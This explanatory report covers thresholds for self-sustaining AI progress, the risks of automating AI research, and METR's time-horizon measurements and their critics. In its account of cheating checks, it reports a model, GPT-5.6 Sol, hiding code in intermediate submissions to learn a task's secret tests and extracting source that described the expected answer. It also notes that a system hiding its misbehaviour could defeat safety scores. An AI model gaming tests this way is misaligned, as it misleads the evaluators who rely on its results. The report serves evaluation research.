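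An experiment could help more than further arguments about old data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

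Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human staff or computing. They break the loop into three links:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three links' strengths exceeds 1. The authors set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5 from the historical relation between computing and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive.

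Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimate that Claude has made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, so the loop was probably even weaker. However, they think each point has become more valuable over time, so an average over a year or more could miss a recent crossing of the threshold.

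Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold differently. His reproduction number works much like that of an infectious disease. It equals the amount by which an AI improvement could raise later research productivity, times the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, 60% of the benefit survives, and the next step is 5% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.2, which is above 1, so small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

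In Burtsev's model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing this number. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI improvement has begun to sustain itself, and a company could cross the threshold before its benchmark scores looked unusual. This makes it hard to use trend data as an early warning. Measuring one company may not be enough either, because improvements that spread between companies can make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is.

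Burtsev also shows that self-amplification can be temporary, since progress gets harder as a line of research runs out. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way it could end. If AI improves some parts of model training but not others, the neglected parts eventually limit overall progress. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency once. They expect faster progress first in work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, and are less sure that it would spread to abilities like research taste.

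Limits on data and money could also slow AI progress. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data, which may be harder for AI to produce in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow. AI companies' budgets could also grow too fast for the economy to finance. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective computing, which combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more confident in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

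### Why faster progress counts as a risk

Faster progress would also bring AI's benefits sooner, including new medical treatments. The danger is mostly that society's responses cannot speed up with it. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Testing, legislation and retraining workers are also slow.

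Safety research might also fall behind capabilities research. In their paper on measuring research automation, Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. Agents improve fastest at work with a clear score, and a system that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety score meaningless.

Acceleration could also concentrate power. A small technical lead could become decisive if the leader's progress compounds faster than its rivals can keep up. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that this prospect could tempt rival states to threaten or take pre-emptive action. If AI systems did the work of large research teams, a few people could make decisions that now require the cooperation of thousands.

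Human understanding may fall behind even at companies that try to keep up. People who no longer write code or run experiments can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and did not finish significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also quote staff at AI companies, including an OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code any more. The quotations are anecdotes, but the experiments support the same concern.

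Automation could also make oversight easier. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But careful human review is part of the slow 40% in the worked example, so the faster the agents become, the more time a company saves by cutting review. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to counter that pressure. The people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance, and work on it would stop if they could not.

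### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

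Participants agreed about the danger of an explosion but disagreed about how likely one was. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants attributed this split to company researchers' direct experience of fast progress. Others pointed to incentives, since companies gain from exaggerating their prospects and academics can lose standing by taking the idea seriously. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

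The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some participants through recommendations, so the counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviews also predate the agents of 2026. They are most useful for the participants' reasoning, especially about red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them.

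Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, can stop reflecting the danger it is meant to represent. A broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure, partly because ordinary software already helps to improve AI. A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance.

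Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep the AI systems most useful for research to themselves. In that case, such reports might be the only way for outsiders to learn that AI progress had sped up.

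## Time-horizon tests: how they work and what they found

METR's time-horizon tests, which rate agents by the length of task they can finish, are the best-known attempt by outsiders to measure the models that companies release. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since changed the tasks twice. METR wrote in a 2025 blog post with the same title as the paper that it measures length because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

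### Choosing the tasks

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven more were RE-Bench's eight-hour machine-learning problems. METR wrote the other 66 to measure older models, which failed at everything longer than a minute. These take people less than a minute, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

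Longer tasks look more like real work. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a stock-trading simulation run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

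Software scores every task. When a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure, so an agent that completes most of a hard research problem gets the same result as one that does nothing. METR had at least one person complete each task, which ruled out impossible ones, and it keeps most tasks private to keep them out of training data.

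Some tasks are variants of one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so four similar tasks together count as much as two unrelated ones.

### Timing people

METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks in the same computer environment as the agents. They earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people took one, two and eight hours, the ordinary average would be about 3.7 hours and the geometric mean about 2.5.

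Kwa and colleagues treated RE-Bench differently because METR had asked people to get the best score they could instead of finishing as fast as possible. They gave each problem a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long tasks take. For HCAST, it kept the 286 successful attempts out of about 460. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who failed would presumably have needed more time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for the failures raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

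Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, so METR often estimates how long they would take instead. In 2025 it did this for 21 of the HCAST tasks. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The newest models' horizons depend most on those long tasks, so they are based on the weakest human data.

### Running the agents and checking for cheating

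METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then makes six independent runs of each task in a separate, larger test set (Kwa and colleagues made about eight). A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need fixing.

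METR next looks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers decide which scores to change. When a model cheats often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, these decisions can affect the result more than the rest of the analysis does. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to do its best.

Changing the software that runs the agents had a much smaller effect. In January 2026 METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, METR found that GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.1) to 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4), while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes (56 to 247) to 164 minutes (71 to 437). The intervals overlap heavily, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI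 model, o3, performed better on the old system, perhaps because its scaffold suited them.

### From pass rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Success becomes less common as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across models. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which is an S-shaped curve that goes from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

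*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes people. The fit gives *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

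*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves, and the estimates changed to about 12 hours and 70 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate.

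An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, so 10.3^β = 4, and β is about 0.59. For a 40-hour task, *h*/*t* is 12/40, or 0.3. The odds are 0.3^0.59, or about 0.49, which means a 33% chance of success. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Time the task takes people | Predicted chance that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
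| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR considers this suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 33% is also only as accurate as the 12-hour estimate used to calculate it. With the same β, a horizon of 5.3 hours would give 23%, and 66 hours would give 57%.

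Raw results on the long tasks roughly match the curve's predictions. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

The curve for Opus 4.6 is flatter than those for earlier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which gives a β of about 1. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold but the 80% horizon only about fivefold, so reliability improved more slowly than one would infer from the 50% horizon alone. Some of the flattening may be an artefact, because errors in the human times for long tasks also flatten a fitted curve.

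The formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with a more flexible curve and found it nearly true, except that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

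### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. To get the confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation 10,000 times on data randomly resampled by task family, then by task within each family, then by run.

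The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every model's horizon goes up together and the slope of the line hardly changes. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

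METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising, but both fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much worse than an exponential trend. METR does not fit a trend that eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

### March 2025: an hour, doubling every seven months

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to early 2025, starting with GPT-2. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, so it slightly more than tripled each year. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

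Kwa and colleagues checked the trend in several ways. Using only models since 2023 and leaving out the very short tasks, they got a doubling time of 191 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of bugs and other issues from real software projects, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. The researchers suspected that people had underestimated how long the easiest SWE-bench problems take, which would make weak models look worse and growth look faster.

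Contractors read transcripts of the runs to find out why newer models did better. One reason was that they adapted better to mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, for instance by submitting an answer without checking it.

If the 2025 trend continued, the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues warned that the growth rate could change, and it soon became clear that horizons had grown faster since 2023 than over the long run.

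### January 2026: more tasks and a faster trend

METR's revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks to the earlier version. It removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for five of them, in order of release, with 95% intervals in brackets.

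| Model | 170-task suite | 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Older models had shorter estimated horizons on the new suite than on the old one, and recent models had longer ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days (107 to 161) on the new suite, compared with 165 days (129 to 211) on the old one. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days on the new suite and every 109 on the old, but METR gave no intervals for these figures. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A large part of the apparent acceleration between the two suites therefore comes from the change in the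 test rather than from the models.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days on both suites. METR had not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so it reused their old estimates. "Seven months" and "four months" can both be correct doubling times for METR's trend, because the first is measured from 2019 and the second from 2023.

### Spring 2026: the suite runs out

The new tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, and its top fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months later, and the top of its interval is more than five times its central estimate.

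Time-horizon estimates become imprecise when the test saturates, meaning a model passes nearly all the long tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. With few failures to locate that length, a change in one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. If a model passed every task, the data would look the same whether its horizon was 30 hours or 3,000.

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, METR could tell that the best models had long time horizons but could not reliably measure how long they were. Cotra had expected this in March and doubted that her colleagues could write similar tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

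### November 2026: a working week

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. It also included a few tasks that depend on judgement, where models remain weaker than people. The update includes an account of how METR estimated task difficulty, and appendices on time-horizon diagnostics and a modelling method called MCI.

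*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It attributes both figures to The Information, a technology news outlet, and gives no uncertainty range for either. Both are probably quite uncertain, since most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

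A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is inside METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days. The update is therefore good evidence that the fast trend since 2023 continued, but weak evidence that it sped up further. The longest horizon METR had published in March 2025 was about one hour. Growing from there to a working week of about 40 hours in 20 months takes 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. This rough check gives a similar rate, although the two measurements come from different tasks.

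The result also shows that forecasts from the older trend were much too low. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. The November estimate falls between her two forecasts. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach a working month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation.

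### What a horizon does not mean

According to METR's results page, a common misreading is to confuse the horizon with the time the agent itself runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up.

The human times also come from people who are new to the work. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and people, but most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a codebase. METR compares the people it times to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours could take a maintainer less than two.

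An agent may succeed every time on some tasks of about the same length as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to use an agent for a particular job would therefore learn more from trying it on that job than from its horizon.

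An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job, because the test tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the length of the horizon differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

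Readers often ask for a horizon at 99% reliability, which would be closer to what many employers need. METR does not publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The Opus 4.6 curve, for example, implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to show a trend like those at 50% and 80%.

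The chart also omits some of the best models. METR publishes a horizon only for public models, and only once it has an estimate it is confident in, which can take a long time. In May 2026, its results page had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

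This distinction gets harder to apply as horizons grow. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, while teams routinely divide projects that take months. Many large software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In that case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

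## Does the time horizon measure general autonomy?

METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, but people cite them in arguments about jobs, investment and AI takeover. These arguments depend on three assumptions: that an hour means the same thing at every point on the scale, that passing a test task means producing usable work, and that agents good at the test tasks are also good at other work. Critics have questioned all three. METR's staff accept much of the criticism, so the disagreement is mostly about how much people can still conclude from the chart.

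### Are equal multiples equal steps?

Tenfold increases in time horizon, which look equal on METR's chart, represent equal progress only if tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. It gives every AI model an ability α and every task a difficulty θ:

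log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − βθ

Here *p* is the chance of success and β is the same for all models. METR's method in effect assumes that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let θ follow any curve that never goes down, and let individual tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests. The curve came out close to straight except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where the longest tasks are barely harder for AI than the shortest.

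A model whose horizon grows from 4 minutes to 15 has therefore improved very little. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they tried. For some GPT-4-era models, the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. In March, METR (2026) had considered how its estimates would change if a task's difficulty for AI could differ from the time it takes humans, and thought a shift that large was relatively unlikely.

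This problem hardly affects today's models, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their ability scores are not in units of time, but when rescaled they reproduced METR's chart almost exactly. The chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its figures in hours are unreliable. However, they warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond about 30 hours, where the data stop. If difficulty were flat between week-long and month-long tasks, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability.

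The choice of scale also affects how dramatic the growth looks. In a discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, while the time horizon roughly tripled. A METR researcher, speaking personally, explained that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of the time they take humans and that models' raw scores rise at a steady rate, so a steady gain in score becomes repeated doubling in hours. Fitting a different curve to each model's results still gave exponential growth, and another reader got a similar trend without assuming any curve.

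So the doubling depends on treating human time as the natural unit of difficulty, not on METR's choice of curve. Hours are a good unit if the human times are accurate, because they have a practical meaning that points on a test lack.

### Too few long tasks

In 2025 the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. This happened because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled down the whole fitted curve used to estimate the horizon.

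By 2026 the shortage had moved to longer tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20 hours. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The usual four or so attempts would cost $32,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

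METR therefore uses an expert's estimate where it has no valid measurement. Nguyen and Fithian report that it did this for 29% of the 228 human times. Random errors in these times add little uncertainty to the results. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the models' confidence intervals widened by only 14%.

A consistent error in one direction is worse, and it distorts the doubling time more over short periods than long ones. Suppose METR overstated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of 2.3, the usual spread between people, and got the shortest ones right. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. The error would account for 1.2 of those, so a doubling time of seven months would really be 7.7. But the growth from one hour in March 2025 to a working week in November 2026 is only 5.3 doublings, so the same error would change that doubling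 time from 3.8 months to 4.9.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, came to a similar view in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. He still believed in the long-run trend, but he passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks had no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress had accelerated in 2025. He also thought people read too much into the estimates for single models. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

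### Whose hours are they?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR based its human times on people recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks, and had only around three successful times per task, many of them from the same people. He doesn't think so few people can represent software engineers, let alone humans in general.

Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR offered bonuses for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task. Even so, the bonuses make the incentive less one-sided than he suggests. On a task that takes people four hours on average, at $80 an hour, a worker who finishes an hour sooner loses $80 in wages, but the fastest worker earns a $320 bonus. Hurrying raises expected pay if it increases the worker's chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points, which is plausible with three or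 four competitors. Hourly pay may still have slowed some people down, but nobody has measured by how much.

Unfamiliarity with the work probably matters more than pay. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up a network connection. This overhead may help explain why the maintainers of METR's own software were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors at working on it.

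METR agrees that its task times probably overstate how long an expert would need, but considers newcomers a fair comparison for agents that also lack background. That is reasonable for some dangers. An agent that broke into an unfamiliar computer system would know as little about it as METR's contractors know about their tasks. But an agent that took over research at an AI company would replace people who have worked on the same code for years, so a horizon based on newcomers makes such a takeover look closer than it is. Companies can give agents background, so the difference might shrink in practice.

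Witkin argues that even the trend is unreliable, because specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Correcting for this would shorten the long tasks most and lower the estimated growth rate. The time people spend reading instructions biases the trend the other way, since it inflates the times for short tasks most. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time. Only METR has the data to test that.

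Witkin's conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. When a reader of Transformer, which published his essay, argued that the graph must contain some signal, Witkin replied that people shouldn't change their minds at all because of it. But every model faces the same tasks, so errors in the human times can't explain why newer models pass tasks that older ones failed. If the improvement isn't real, something must have made the tasks easier for newer models.

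### Tasks that companies train on

Models may have seen the answers in their training data, which would let them pass tasks without having the skills being tested. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's 2025 suite, have public solutions. He was able to check 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public.

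Companies can also train on similar tasks without seeing METR's. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the tasks lasting between one and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company could buy or generate many similar problems to train on. Companies have commercial reasons to want these skills, so the post doesn't accuse any of them of doing this to look good on the chart. It argues that the chart measures the skills companies are working on hardest, so progress on it is unlikely to carry over to everything else.

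Kwa largely agreed. He wrote for METR that anything software can score can become training material, so a test that doesn't overstate models' abilities has to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies build for training, which is hard to achieve. METR also tends to write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could skew its tests toward areas where progress is about to happen.

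A model that has practised thousands of machine-learning problems may really be better at machine learning, which is the skill that automated AI research needs. That models are trained on the test's subjects is therefore a weak objection to using time horizons as a warning about research automation, but a strong objection to using them to predict when AI will do most jobs.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. The 2025 paper lists differences that Witkin considers damning. Agents don't have to deal with other agents, rarely have to economise on a limited resource and seldom face a task where one mistake is fatal. Their environment mostly changes only when they act. METR scored its tasks on 16 signs of messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

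The 30% figure is out of date, because the best model in that comparison had a time horizon of about an hour. It is also hard to interpret, because Witkin doesn't adjust for task length and the messier tasks may have been longer. The list of differences is still relevant to loss of control, because an agent trying to avoid shutdown would encounter nearly all of them.

### Passing a test and doing the job

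Software does the scoring, so code that passes the tests counts as a success even if nobody would want to use it. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff read agents' code for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They checked whether each piece could go into the project without substantial extra work, looking for problems such as missing functions, tests and documentation. The agents often wrote working code that the project could not have used as it stood.

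In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which code a project accepts, to review 296 changes that five AI models had written to solve SWE-bench Verified problems from three open-source projects. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and it did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

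Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. Scores based on their decisions were 24 percentage points lower on average than scores from the tests. Some rejected changes were just badly written, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The tests rarely failed valid changes. For 27 issues, maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, and they found valid ones for only one issue.

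A gap this large would greatly shorten a time horizon. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent that always passed the tests would produce acceptable work only half the time, so its 50% horizon would drop to the shortest tasks.

METR does not claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

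The study is much less informative about the trend. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this difference was only marginally significant. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

Agents sometimes pass tasks by cheating, so the reliability of a long time horizon depends on how well evaluators review the runs behind it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted such runs, the estimated horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks, and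 the resulting 95% interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five working years. METR thinks that its prompts and the wording of its tasks may also affect how often models cheat.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

Some early commentators expected the exponential trend to hold only for software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this with nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some indication of how long the tasks take people. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as it does on its own tasks, so the individual estimates are rough.

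| Kind of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

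The differences in level are huge. In an even starker example from Kwa's note for METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Part of the gap in computer use may come from poor perception rather than weak planning. In OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But a model that fails a task because it misses a button still can't do that task alone.

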